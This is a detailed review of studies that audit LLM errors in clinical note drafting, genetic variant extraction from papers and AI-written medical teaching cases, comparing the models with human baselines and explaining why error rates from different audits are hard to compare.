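Asgari and colleagues, the Tortus AI team that used GPT-4, counted by the sentence. Besides the unsupported or contradicted statements in 1.47% of note sentences, their 50 doctors found omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences, as Fox and colleagues report. The transcripts were so much longer (49,590 sentences against 12,999) that this comes to about 1,710 omissions and 190 other errors, so roughly 90% of the errors were omissions. (The two kinds of sentence aren't strictly equivalent, since a patient may take three sentences to convey one fact.)

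In most human audits, scribes leave things out more often than they make things up. Omissions make up between 54% and 86% of errors in the audits that Fox and colleagues compare with their own. Their own figure is 23.1%, and the strict instruction probably explains much of the difference.

### Summaries of hospital records

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compares discharge narratives written by an LLM and by physicians for 100 randomly chosen stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco. Twenty-two senior physicians judged the quality of the narratives without knowing which were the LLM's. The researchers did the analysis in July 2024, so the error rates are for an LLM available at that time.

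The LLM's narratives contained 2.91 errors on average and the physicians' contained 1.82. Most of the extra errors seem to have been minor. On a harm scale from 0 to 7, the average error scored almost the same in both groups (1.35 for the LLM and 1.34 for the physicians), and six of the LLM's errors and five of the physicians' had the potential for permanent harm or worse. But smaller errors add up, and reviewers rated the potential harm of a whole narrative higher for the LLM (0.84) than for the physicians (0.36), though low for both.

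The reviewers found the LLM's narratives more concise and less comprehensive. These were short stays, so the LLM may do worse on the record of the man who spent three weeks in hospital.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* covers two even older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Reviewers compared summaries of 100 emergency visits with the doctors' original notes and found fabrications and omissions, whose potential for harm was low on average. Different types of error seemed to occur in different parts of the summaries. If newer models consistently show such a pattern, reviewers could concentrate on the riskiest passages.

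Automated scores would make such audits cheaper, but Deschepper writes in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* that these scores often fail to capture clinical relevance and safety. The project at Ghent University Hospital therefore relied on experts to develop its method for evaluating summaries by GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

Experts disagree with one another, though. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were genuine. The clinicians' agreement was 0.24, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The results of an audit with one reviewer per document may therefore depend nearly as much on the reviewer as on the software. Adding a second reviewer mostly reveals the disagreement without settling it.

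### Human notes contain errors too

Doctors forget things, mishear patients and paste in old text, so an error rate for AI drafts means little without the error rate for human notes on the same patients. The San Francisco comparison provides that baseline for discharge narratives, with doctors averaging 1.82 errors per narrative.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and physician notes for 97 real outpatient visits from October 2024. Suki's AI scribe wrote one note for each visit, and a specialist who hadn't been there wrote another from the same recording and transcript. Two clinicians from the specialty then reviewed both notes. They had access to the recording but didn't know who had written which note. They flagged fabrication in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

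Reviewers found fabrication in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the human notes, a difference of 11 percentage points. The 20% isn't a reliable rate for ordinary human notes, because one physician per specialty wrote them all and none of these physicians had met the patients. The reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about fabrication, so a note with one stray detail counted the same as a note with an invented allergy. Several of the researchers worked for Suki, although the result wasn't especially flattering to its product.

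The reviewers still preferred the AI notes, by 47% to 39%. They rated them more thorough (4.22 out of 5 against 3.80) and better organised, but less accurate and much wordier. The thoroughness result is surprising because scribes often leave things out, and it suggests that doctors writing visit notes leave out even more. This advantage may not extend to long records, since the LLM's discharge narratives in San Francisco were less comprehensive than the doctors'.

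Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration found a much larger gap in favour of humans. They gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing their origin. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the human notes scored higher in every case. In a case of back pain, the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, according to Federal Practitioner.

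The recordings were fairly demanding. NEJM Clinician lists accented speech in two visits, background noise in one and masks in one, and the gap was wider with noise or masks. The researchers' contracts prevented them from interpreting the results for individual vendors, so outsiders can't tell whether a few very bad products lowered the average. The rating scale is also a weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which two ratings of the same emergency notes on the scale's original version correlated at only 0.07. Reddy and colleagues used six raters for each note, which helps, and a gap of more than 20 points is hard to attribute to inconsistent raters.

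A small outpatient trial had the opposite result. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 18 AI notes averaged 37.06 points out of 40, while clinicians' notes on the same appointments averaged 34.6. The results may differ because these clinicians wrote their notes as part of the clinic's usual practice, presumably between patients, whereas Reddy and colleagues' clinicians wrote theirs for a study, from a recording. AI scribes may therefore produce better notes than doctors usually have time to write, even if doctors could write better ones with more time.

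Even in the trial that favoured AI overall, the clinicians' notes scored slightly higher for accuracy. Physicians' notes also scored higher in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, a 2024 evaluation of the notes that emergency doctors write for the team taking over a patient. They received full marks for correctness in 91% of ratings, compared with 65% for the LLM's notes.

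| Documents compared | Measure | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on 97 outpatient visits | Notes flagged for fabrication | 31% | 20% |
| Discharge narratives for 100 stays | Errors per narrative | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Emergency handoff notes | Correctness, out of 5 | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| 18 pairs of outpatient notes | Accuracy, out of 5 | 4.67 | 4.83 |

The human documents did better in every row, although 18 pairs are too few for a difference of 0.16 to mean much by itself. The objection is partly right, because human notes contain enough errors that a perfect record is the wrong standard for a scribe. But these comparisons don't support the idea that unedited AI drafts are already as accurate as what doctors write. The software in at least the first three rows dates from 2024 or earlier, and the gap may have narrowed since. The 2026 audit can't show whether it has, because it had no human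 notes for comparison.

### Why rates from different audits can't be ranked

Fox and colleagues explain that NHS England requires organisations to obtain a scribe supplier's rate of errors and omissions. There is no agreed method for producing that rate, so two suppliers can report honestly and still give figures that aren't comparable. A hospital that chooses the scribe with the lowest published error rate may therefore not be choosing the most accurate one.

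The simplest obstacle to comparing audits is that they can count errors in different units. If ten notes of 30 sentences each contain six faulty sentences, spread over three of the notes, an auditor could report errors in 30% of notes, errors in 2% of sentences, or 0.6 errors per note. All three figures are correct, but the per-sentence rate makes the notes look most accurate.

Auditors also look for different things. Fox and colleagues didn't search for wrong clinical codes or stigmatising language, so their audit can't show how often either occurred. They also mention a company that advertises a 90.2% rate for capturing information from the visit. The company counts only major or critical omissions as failures, but a buyer can't tell that from the percentage.

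The standard of review can change the result severalfold, even with the same notes and the same unit. The rise from 9.3% to 79.0% is the clearest case, but two scribe companies have seen similar effects in their own products. Either could have moved from the bottom of a ranking to the top without changing its scribe. One company's researchers reduced the share of flagged notes from 35.2% to 9.1% by treating reasonable clinical inferences as supported. In the other company's study, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the same notes.

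Agreement between two audits may be partly luck. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in a pilot where physicians assessed their own drafts, but the two methods had little in common except that both counted the share of notes with omissions.

A fair comparison gives every product the same consultations and applies one standard of review to all the notes. One crossover trial with 18 emergency physicians came close to this. According to the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, notes from the scribe DAX scored 39 and notes from its competitor Abridge scored 36.5 on a version of the quality scale that Reddy and colleagues used. The difference between the two products is meaningful in that setting, but it cannot be used to compare either one with a scribe that another team tested elsewhere.

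Even a shared test may not produce a stable ranking. In the 2026 audit, Scribe C had the highest share of verified candidates under the strict instruction and Scribe B under the lenient one. Under the strict instruction, the rates of faulty notes were 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C, but A received a clean transcript while the others worked from audio. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on model calls for their 565 notes, so a hospital could afford to repeat the audit on its own consultations. But they warn that a sample of 115 notes wouldn't reliably distinguish two products whose rates differ by ten percentage points.

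### Drafts and signed notes

Nearly all of these figures describe drafts that nobody had edited. What goes into the patient's record is the note after review, and for that

errors in the signed note = errors in the draft − errors corrected + errors introduced in editing

An audit of drafts measures only the first term on the right, although the share of errors that reviewers correct can change the result severalfold. Fox and colleagues suspect that invented dates and other fluent errors often survive review, but they acknowledge inferring this from the form of the errors rather than measuring it.

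Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow who led an earlier audit of five scribes, made the same criticism of Reddy and colleagues' study. She told Federal Practitioner that no current research examined the edited note that ends up in the chart.

*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* compared AI and human scribes in 710 emergency visits. When physicians used the AI scribe, note quality was similar for adults and lower for children, but the physicians also typed more of the note themselves and spent longer in the notes section of the record. If the raters scored the finished notes, part of the quality they credited to the AI scribe was the physicians' own work.

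An audit against the transcript also misses anything nobody said aloud, such as a finding from a silent examination. The finding will be missing from the draft too, and it stays missing from the record unless the doctor adds it before signing. Video might prevent some of these omissions. In a simulated study of medication histories that Fox and colleagues cite, adding video removed almost all the omissions that occurred with audio alone.

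Most of the paired studies compare a doctor's finished text with a machine's first draft, which understates the quality of AI-assisted notes if doctors edit well. For a hospital deciding whether to adopt an AI scribe, the relevant comparison is between notes that doctors wrote themselves and notes that they drafted with AI, reviewed at their usual speed and signed.

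## Tests of variant and gene extraction from papers and reports

Extracting genetic variants is easier to score than summarising. Auditors can disagree about whether a detail missing from a visit note matters, but they have less room to disagree about a variant's name, because one wrong digit makes it refer to different DNA. A model can still copy the name perfectly and attach it to the wrong patient or overstate what the paper showed.

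### What a usable record contains

Suppose a paper on inherited breast cancer describes a woman with "BRCA1 185delAG", a real and well-known variant. A curator might record this invented patient as follows.

| Field | Entry | Why the record needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | *BRCA1* | Positions mean nothing without the gene |
| Reference transcript | NM_007294.4 | The sequence on which the position is counted |
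| HGVS name | c.68_69del | The exact change |
| Genome build | GRCh38, chromosome 17 | The same base has a different number in the older build, GRCh37 |
| Patient | Family 4, elder sister | Links the variant to a medical history |
| Number of copies | One | One altered copy raises cancer risk here, but many diseases require two |
| Classification | Pathogenic (disease-causing), with evidence and date | Classifications change as evidence accumulates |

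### One variant with several names

The name 185delAG comes from the 1990s, when geneticists counted from the start of an early *BRCA1* reference sequence. The part that codes for protein begins at base 120 of that sequence. HGVS names count from the start of the coding part, so converting the old number means subtracting 119:

185 − 119 = 66

The older name for the BRCA1 variant 185delAG uses numbering that starts 119 bases before the coding sequence, so it points to coding bases 66 and 67. The modern name is c.68_69del because bases 66 to 69 read AGAG, removing either AG leaves the same sequence, and HGVS rules require the last position when several describe the same change. Some papers also call the variant 187delAG, which converts directly to position 68. Readers can confirm that these names belong to one record in ClinVar, a public archive of variants and their classifications.

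An LLM that treated the old number as a modern one would write c.185_186del, a well-formed name that refers to a C and a T more than a hundred bases further on. Deleting those bases would also disrupt the rest of the protein, so the mistake looks as medically serious as the real variant. Validation software could catch the error if the model wrote c.185_186delAG, because those bases aren't A and G, but it would find nothing wrong with c.185_186del.

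The choice of transcript can also cause errors. Cells make several versions of the *BRCA1* message, and databases number the bases in each one separately. This hardly matters for 185delAG, which lies near the start, before the two main versions diverge. But another well-known variant, 5382insC, is c.5266dup on transcript NM_007294.4 and c.5329dup on NM_007300.4, which has 63 extra coding bases before that point. A record that combines the first transcript with the second number describes a variant the patient doesn't have.

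A model that receives only a paper's main PDF may extract the right variant but assign it to the wrong patient. Suppose the main text describes one woman in detail and mentions that "one participant" carried 185delAG, while a supplementary table shows that the carrier was someone else. Without the table, the model may attribute the variant to the woman.

### Checking a record step by step

1. Find the variant in the source. The curator searches the text, tables, figures and supplement for every name the paper might use, including 185delAG, 187delAG, c.68_69del and the protein name, p.Glu23fs.
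2. Match the transcript. The paper may give it in the methods or a table heading. If it doesn't, the curator can test which transcript fits the stated bases and protein change, and should record that she inferred it.
3. Validate the notation. Tools such as VariantValidator and Mutalyzer check the name against the reference sequence and convert it to other forms.
4. Match the patient. The curator follows the table row from the variant to the patient's identifier, and from there to the diagnosis and number of copies. In a family study, she also makes sure the variant belongs to the patient and not to a sister.
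5. Compare the classification with current databases. If a paper from 2009 calls a variant pathogenic and ClinVar now lists it as benign, the record should show both, with dates.

Even when a variant's notation is valid, a curator still has to find the variant in the paper. The validator receives only the name, so c.68_69del passes whether or not the paper reports it. An LLM could plausibly add this variant when extracting from a paper about other *BRCA1* variants, because the gene and the variant occur together so often in training text. The curator also has to read the paper for variants that the model left out.

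The same steps apply to a laboratory's sequencing report. It usually lists the transcript and classification beside the variant, which should make checking quicker. The benchmarks below all used published papers, so their error rates may not apply to reports.

### Finding the variant in a paper

Much of the test material comes from ClinGen, a US-funded programme whose expert panels classify variants and publish their reasons. *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining* (Saadat and Fellay, 2026) tested two OpenAI models, gpt-4o-mini from 2024 and o4-mini from 2025, on 466 pairs of a variant and a paper that ClinGen's curators had cited for it. Each model was given the paper and a list of the variant's names. It had to find the variant in the paper, then decide whether the paper's laboratory experiments showed that the variant damaged the protein's function.

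The study reports 96% accuracy for o4-mini, but only for pairs in which the model found the variant and reached a decision. The outcomes for the other pairs can be calculated from the published rates.

| | gpt-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 466 | 466 |
| Variant found | 339 | 323 |
| Decision reached | 337 | 296 |
| Decision correct | 312 | 285 |
| Decision wrong | 25 | 11 |

By this count, o4-mini answered 61% of all pairs correctly. The older model answered more pairs correctly but also made more than twice as many errors. o4-mini's behaviour is probably better for a curator, because she reviews unmatched pairs manually but may not notice a wrong decision.

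A score of 96% is only about six points higher than a program would get by always answering "damaging", because about 90% of the decided cases involved damaging variants. The harmless variants are a better test, on which gpt-4o-mini wrongly answered "damaging" for 22 of 35 and o4-mini for 5 of 29. Both models graded the strength of the evidence on ClinGen's four-level scale with only about 35% accuracy. That grade often depends on control experiments that papers describe in figures or supplements.

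Every variant in that test had a paper cited for it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoPM3*, also tested variants that the paper didn't report. They added an equal number of decoys to 195 genuine variant-paper pairs by shuffling real variants among the papers. A notation validator would presumably pass all the decoys and so score 50%. AutoPM3, which combines small open models with software that searches for alternative names, scored 86.1%.

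AutoPM3 also looked for second variants. In a recessive disease, both copies of a gene are faulty, often with a different variant on each, so a record that lists only one of the two is incomplete. AutoPM3 found 72.5% of the second variants, while the simpler systems it was compared with, some using much larger models, found less than 30%. The researchers did not judge this task by precision, the share of reported variants that are correct, because false hits were cumbersome to detect, so the results don't show how many false second variants a curator would have to remove.

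Many of AutoPM3's misses involved facts that appeared only in figures or supplements, which the system couldn't read. Others came from mishandled tables. The tests used structured article files, but curators usually have PDFs. The free PDF converters the researchers tried often lost table headers, merged cells or cut off rows. Without its header, a column of the mothers' variants could be mistaken for the patients' variants.

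Searching by number creates false matches too. Li and colleagues had to filter out cases such as a frequency of 0.93884, which matched a search for position 388. According to *Variomes*, a paper on a competing search engine, the popular literature search tool LitVar returns papers on any variation at the same location, even if the curator asked for one exact change.

### Judging what the paper shows

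In an early test, Aronson, Machini and colleagues gave GPT-4 series models 72 pairs of articles and variants (*Preparing to Integrate Generative Pretrained Transformer Series 4 models into Genetic Variant Assessment Clinical Workflow*, 2023; published in *NEJM AI* in 2024). The models had to determine whether the article contained laboratory evidence about the variant, and whether that evidence pointed to a pathogenic variant, a benign one or neither.

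The researchers expected one test run to be enough, but the answers changed when they repeated it. They had set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, and for later runs of GPT-4 Turbo they also fixed the seed of the random number generator. The answers still varied within a single day. Over the last 20 runs, 74.0% of the model's "pathogenic" answers were correct on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A laboratory that ran the test once could easily have measured 69% or 79%.

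In those 20 runs, GPT-4 Turbo never labelled pathogenic evidence benign, or the reverse. Its errors were to treat intermediate or inconclusive evidence as clear, or clear evidence as intermediate or inconclusive. Performance also seemed to drift between days until late January 2024, though variation between runs might explain that. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where most of the researchers worked, warns that a developer who tests a tool only once could put an unsafe one into use. These models are now old, but repeating a test of 72 papers is an easy precaution with any model.

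Newer models have had trouble with the same kind of judgement. In *CGBench*, Queen, Zhang and Zou (2025) gave eight models from 2024 and 2025 a paper, a variant and one of ClinGen's criteria, and asked whether the paper met the criterion. Curators had answered yes in 43% of cases, but four of the models answered yes in about two-thirds. GPT-4o answered yes in 56% of the cases where curators had answered no. Curators who use such a model can expect it to overstate how much a paper proves.

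Models can also give a wrong explanation for a correct answer. In a related task, the models chose which criterion a paper met. When GPT-4o chose correctly, its explanation matched the curators' in only 49% of cases, or 70% after it had seen 30 examples. Another language model judged the matches and made some errors, and an explanation that differs from the curators' isn't always wrong. Still, a curator who checks only the chosen criterion could save a false description of the experiment, which a colleague might rely on when reclassifying the variant years later.

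### Genes, diseases and phenotypes

*Benchmarking commercial large language models for gene–disease–phenotype extraction* (Yin, Leung and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores, but on a simpler task. The researchers tested seven models on 406 papers about 180 genes that cause congenital heart disease. The models extracted four fields: the gene's symbol, its full name, the disease, and the phenotype (here, the kinds of heart defect). The researchers compared the results with CHDgene, a database compiled by hand by experts. Grok-4 averaged 97.6% across the four fields, GPT-5 94.0% and Qwen-3.5 92.9%. GPT-4o had the lowest score, 87.7%.

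The scoring was generous. The researchers pooled a model's answers from all the papers on a gene and counted a field as correct if at least one answer matched the database. A model could therefore pass on phenotype by finding one heart defect out of five, in one paper out of three. Suppose a model gets a field right in 70% of papers, and its errors in different papers are independent. For a gene with two papers, the chance of at least one correct answer is

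1 − 0.3² = 0.91

so a score above 90% is compatible with failure in almost a third of papers. Yin and colleagues themselves warn that reliability per paper may be lower than their figures.

The models mostly handled gene symbols well but had more trouble with phenotypes. They missed some defects, which papers may list at length, put in supplements or describe in unusual words. They also overpredicted common defects, and sometimes wrote just "CHD" (congenital heart disease) where the record needed a specific defect, such as a hole between the lower chambers of the heart. These errors are hard for a curator to spot from the output alone, because a common defect is plausible in almost any patient with the disease.

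Some of the correct answers may not have come from the papers. CHDgene is public, and a model could have learned from its training data which defects go with a well-studied gene. The PDF filenames also contained the gene symbol, so any model that could see them could have copied it from there. To check for false answers, the researchers added 406 papers unrelated to genetics, and the models correctly extracted nothing from them. That is much easier than extracting nothing from a genetics paper that doesn't report the variant in question. The benchmark did not include variants, so its scores don't measure whether a model would extract one such as c.68_69del correctly.

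### Summaries based on curated databases

*VarChat* (De Paoli, Berardelli and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that summarises what is already known about a variant, using abstracts that mention it. If the tool finds none, its language model writes the summary from what it learned in training. The tool shows users whether the summary came from abstracts or from training, but it may list papers in either case. A reader could easily mistake those papers for the source of a summary that the model wrote without them.

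Another approach is to give the model expert-curated records. In *Precision Grounding*, Du, Nagy and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o summarise 50 variants, once with web search and once with data from ClinVar, ClinGen and GenCC, a database of links between genes and diseases. Scores out of 5 were higher with the curated data than with web search, rising from 4.02 to 4.76 for accuracy and from 4.10 to 4.94 for completeness. The model sometimes summarised the wrong variant when it used web search, but the study found no such errors with the curated data.

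The gain in completeness was almost guaranteed, because a full score required information from the same three databases that the researchers had supplied. The improvement in accuracy is more persuasive. The researchers claim that the curated data eliminated clinically harmful errors, but they also report in their error analysis that the model still sometimes overstated how pathogenic a variant was. It's safer to conclude that such errors became less common.

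The method also requires the user to supply the variant's ClinVar identifier, so it doesn't help with the hardest step, which is working out which variant a paper describes. A curator who has misread 185delAG as c.185_186del may look up the wrong record and receive an accurate summary of it. If a paper is the first to report a variant, the databases may hold nothing to summarise.

### A model that checks human entries

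Human curators also make mistakes, and a model can help find them. CIViC is an open database of variants in cancer. Each entry contains a claim about a variant, for example that tumours with it respond to a certain drug, and a link to a paper. In *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Llama-3.1 8B, to judge whether passages from a paper support such a claim, contradict it or fail to settle it.

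The model was right on 89% of test claims when experts selected the passages, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 72% for Gemini 2.5, neither of which had special training. The model's accuracy fell to 85% when software selected the passages. The experts agreed with each other on 77.9% of judgements and mostly differed over whether a detail was stated clearly enough, so some of the model's "errors" may be matters of opinion.

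The researchers then ran the system on 1,431 CIViC entries. They asked the model about each entry three times and flagged it if any answer differed from what the entry implied. They flagged 278 entries, and an expert could check 245 of them against the full text. Of these, 91 (37%) needed revision, had a revision pending or had already been rejected. The other 154 were false alarms.

Only some of the 91 were mistakes in reading a paper. CIViC had already rejected 25. Of the remaining 66, 29 were too general or too specific, and 17 needed a format that the database introduced only in 2023. Another 16 were human errors, such as naming colorectal cancer instead of melanoma, or a drug that the paper hadn't tested.

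The study estimates that reviewing less than a fifth of entries would catch more than half of all errors. The estimate comes from a random sample of 90 entries, in which people found four errors among 14 flagged entries and three among 76 unflagged ones. With only seven errors in the sample, the true share caught could be from about 25% to 84%. If the error rate among unflagged entries holds for the whole set, about 45 faulty entries had no flag. The system is therefore a good way to decide what to read first, but a curator who reads only flagged entries will miss many errors.

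The general-purpose models did better at explaining their answers. In one case, Gemini 2.5 identified a misprint in a paper, which gave the variant S80N as S80I, and confirmed the right name by translating the DNA code given elsewhere in the text. A curator who only matched names would have rejected a correct entry. GPT-4.1 was the best of the four models at explanations, but 14% of its explanations contained major errors. For example, it described a test of ibuprofen that the paper had not done. Curators can use an explanation to find the relevant passage, but they still have to read it themselves.

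### Curator time

Gathering the evidence on one variant by hand can take from half an hour to five hours, according to *PathOS*, a 2017 account of software for cancer laboratories. Li and colleagues report that AutoPM3 takes about 75 seconds per variant and paper, whereas a professional typically needs over an hour to read a paper and extract the information. The 75 seconds doesn't include the time a curator still needs to check the result.

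*GOFlowLLM* comes closer to measuring the whole curation task, although it covers microRNAs (small molecules that regulate genes) rather than variants. With the model's help, curation time fell from about 30 minutes per paper to 5 to 10. In most cases, curators decided from the model's written reasoning without opening the article. The model correctly identified the target gene, the most important part of the record, only about 75% of the time. Curators reportedly found unsupported annotations easy to spot, but at least part of the time saved came from not consulting the source. *Leveraging generative AI to assist biocuration of medical actions for rare disease*, which describes a similar project, reports only the team's impression that curation became faster.

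The variant benchmarks measured how often the models' unreviewed output was wrong, but none measured how often curators miss a model's errors. To measure that, researchers could plant errors such as c.185_186del or a swapped patient in otherwise correct records, give curators the papers and their usual amount of time, and count how many errors reach the database.

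## Expert review of case histories written for teaching

LLMs write teaching cases about invented patients as well as real ones, and readers often can't tell which is which. A lecturer who doubts a line in a case may therefore have no source to check it against, whereas a curator who doubts a variant can go back to the paper.

### Rewritten and invented cases

A lecturer who wants a case of appendicitis in pregnancy might give a language model the record of a woman with a normal temperature and get back a case history that gives her temperature as 38.4°C. Many patients with appendicitis have a fever, so only a reviewer with the record would notice the error. The error matters because the lecturer may have chosen this patient for her normal temperature.

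If the LLM had invented the woman, there would be no source record to check the 38.4°C against. The reviewer would have to check whether the case agrees with guidelines and reference texts, and whether it is consistent with itself. Farrag, El-Zeiny and Ali (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for pharmacotherapy simulations*, found failures of both kinds. Pharmacy students worked through leukaemia cases invented by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek V2. In one session, the model called the drug hydroxyurea "not indicated" and then reported that the patient's white cell count had fallen after hydroxyurea. A careful reader can catch that contradiction without consulting a reference. In the same session, the model recommended blinatumomab, a drug for another type of leukaemia. A reviewer would need specialist knowledge or a guideline to catch that error.

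Experts passed 58.3% of the 103 sessions on clinical accuracy and safety, but more than 80% on teaching design. Nine sessions contained fabricated evidence, some of which gave false results for MORPHO, a real trial of the leukaemia drug gilteritinib. Checking only that the trial existed would not have caught these errors, so reviewers also have to read its results.

Interactive cases need a further check because the model keeps generating text after the reviewer has approved the script. A student might ask a simulated patient with appendicitis about her childhood illnesses, which the script is unlikely to cover. In *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education*, trainees and education consultants edited five cases drafted with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Investigators then ran the cases on an LLM platform, asked questions, and assessed the answers in duplicate for hallucinations.

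Checking a rewritten case against guidelines can introduce errors. If the surgeon in the real case ordered an unusual scan and a reviewer replaces it with the recommended one, the history becomes false. A lecturer may prefer the recommended scan for teaching, but she should then record the replacement as a deliberate change.

### Intended changes and accidental ones

Even a good rewritten case should differ from its record, because de-identification removes or alters details that could identify the patient, such as her name, hospital number, dates and occupation. A line-by-line comparison will turn up both deliberate and accidental changes. To tell them apart, the reviewer needs a list of what the author meant to change. For the woman with appendicitis, the comparison might look like this.

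| Detail | Record | Teaching case | On the list of intended changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 31 | 29 | Yes, two years younger |
| Occupation | Harbour pilot | Office worker | Yes |
| Admission | 3 May | 17 May | Yes, all dates 14 days later |
| Operation | 4 May | 20 May | No, should be 18 May |
| Temperature | 36.9°C | 38.4°C | No |

The entry for dates works because it states a rule. Moving every date by the same number of days preserves the time between any two events:

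(d₂ + 14) − (d₁ + 14) = d₂ − d₁

The real patient had her operation the day after admission, but the patient in the case waits three days. Students might spend half the seminar discussing a delay that never happened. If the list had contained only "dates changed", the reviewer would probably have accepted the error.

Intended changes can also damage the medical content of a case. Readers don't need the woman's occupation to understand her appendicitis, but in a case of lead poisoning the occupation may explain the disease. Making her 20 years older would hide her identity better but make the pregnancy very unlikely. The reviewer therefore has to check that the finished case makes medical sense, as well as compare it with the record. The list of changes is sensitive because it pairs the disguised details with the real ones, so it should be kept with the record rather than in the teaching file.

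Zuo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Pedagogical Efficacy of LLM-Generated Synthetic Data Versus Real-World Clinical Records*, removed direct identifiers from five surgical cases before giving them to Gemini 3.0 Pro. They told the model to preserve the diagnosis, the key clinical cues, the clinical logic and the level of complexity. It is unclear whether a slightly low haemoglobin, for example, counts as a key cue, so a model could change it and arguably still have followed the instruction.

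Zuo and colleagues warn that someone could still identify a patient from a newly generated text. They published the model's five cases but, for privacy, withheld the versions that clinicians had compiled from the same patients, so outside readers can't compare the two. *The Potential of LLMs in Medical Education* (2024) proposes that LLMs write exam questions from electronic health records, which would create the same problem. A lecturer who starts from a published case report avoids this, because anyone with access to the journal can check her version against it.

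### What 72 studies checked

*Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) reviews 72 studies of LLM-written cases, case-based exam questions and simulation scenarios, found in a search that ended in May 2026. In 59 studies, the model received only a prompt. Seven studies supplied textbook chapters or guidelines, and six supplied examples or earlier cases. The review has no category for patient records as input, and none of its many evaluation criteria is fidelity to a source. The patients in this literature are invented, except perhaps in some of the earlier cases.

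Experts reviewed the output in 56 of the 72 studies, usually in panels of ten or fewer. Of the 62 studies that evaluated their material, 38 had experts judge its clinical accuracy. Some experts wrote comments and others rated the material on a scale, and the studies defined accuracy differently. In one study, dermatology cases averaged 4.45 out of 5 for scientific accuracy. This average doesn't show how serious the errors were, because many cases with trivial flaws can have the same average as a nearly perfect set with one dangerous error.

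The most common complaint was missing information. Zouakia and colleagues cite 17 studies that reported incomplete histories or missing clinical details, nine that reported errors in drugs or other treatment, and six that reported inconsistent diagnoses or inappropriate tests. These are counts of studies, not of cases with each problem. Because an invented patient has no record to compare the history against, a detail counts as missing here if students need it to solve the case or if any competent doctor would have asked about it.

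Some errors appear only across a set of cases. The review describes large-scale tests in which generated patients did not match the real distribution of diseases, and stereotyped groups appeared too often. Each patient might be believable, so a panel that reads cases one at a time could approve them all. Someone has to count ages, sexes and ethnic backgrounds across the set and compare the totals with population data.

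Most of this evidence comes from older models. Forty of the studies used models from the GPT-4 family and 21 used GPT-3.5, while only two used GPT-5 models. Zouakia and colleagues didn't formally assess the quality of the studies, so a careful evaluation of 200 cases counts the same as a cursory check of three.

The vendor Sketchy reports in a blog post, *ai generated clinical cases and competency based assessment*, that a 2025 study in *BMC Medical Education* found clinical inaccuracies in nearly one in six LLM-generated cases. The study is probably *Generative AI in medical education* by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, which Zouakia and colleagues cite for hallucinations and inappropriate tests. The figure shouldn't be quoted as a rate of fabrication, because Sketchy's own example of an inaccuracy is a recommendation for a test that isn't standard practice, which is a clinical error whether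 or not the test exists.

The figure may also be very imprecise. According to Zouakia and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues evaluated somewhere between 11 and 100 outputs. A rate of one in six would have a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 48% if it came from 2 faulty cases in 12, and about 10% to 26% if it came from 16 in 96.

### The 202 Japanese vignettes

One of the larger evaluations is *Can AI-Generated Clinical Vignettes in Japanese Be Used Medically and Linguistically?* (Yanagita, Yokokawa and colleagues, 2024). In June 2023, soon after GPT-4's release, the researchers had the model write short cases of 202 common diseases. Three physicians each gave every case up to five points for medical accuracy, and the researchers added the three scores.

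The top category, 13 points or more out of 15, contained 118 cases (58.4%). Yanagita and colleagues say all three physicians judged these cases highly accurate. But two fives and a three also make 13, so a case could reach the top category even if one physician had serious doubts. Another 78 cases scored 10 to 12, which meant they needed modification, and six scored lower.

The paper's conclusion claims "97% medical and linguistic accuracy" after correction by physicians. That percentage combines the top two categories, so it includes the 78 cases that needed modification and is better understood as the share of drafts that a physician could correct.

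One case named a disease that the reviewers didn't recognise, and a few contained drugs that don't exist. A teacher can catch these errors by looking up the names. Treating a brain haemorrhage with anticoagulants, which make bleeding worse, is a more dangerous error, and checking that the names are real won't catch it. Another case prescribed 70 mg of alendronate a week for osteoporosis, an ordinary dose in many countries but not one that Japanese health insurance approves. A reviewer in London might well have accepted it, so an invented case needs checking against the guidelines of the country where its readers will practise.

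The physicians' criteria included whether the age of onset, symptoms and course were typical of the disease. That makes sense for an invented case meant for beginners, but it would penalise a rewritten case for accurately reporting atypical details. The history of the woman whose appendicitis caused no fever would lose a point, and would regain it if the model falsely added a fever.

The cases' scores for Japanese only weakly predicted their medical scores. The correlation was 0.43, so differences in language scores account for about 18% of the variation in medical scores (0.43² ≈ 0.18). The same three people gave both scores, so even this link may partly reflect their overall impression of each case.

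### An expert audit, step by step

In *Generative AI–Assisted Progressive-Disclosure Case-Based Learning for Clinical Reasoning in Occupational Medicine*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V3 to draft cases for students in Chongqing, China. They counted corrections rather than relying only on an overall mark.

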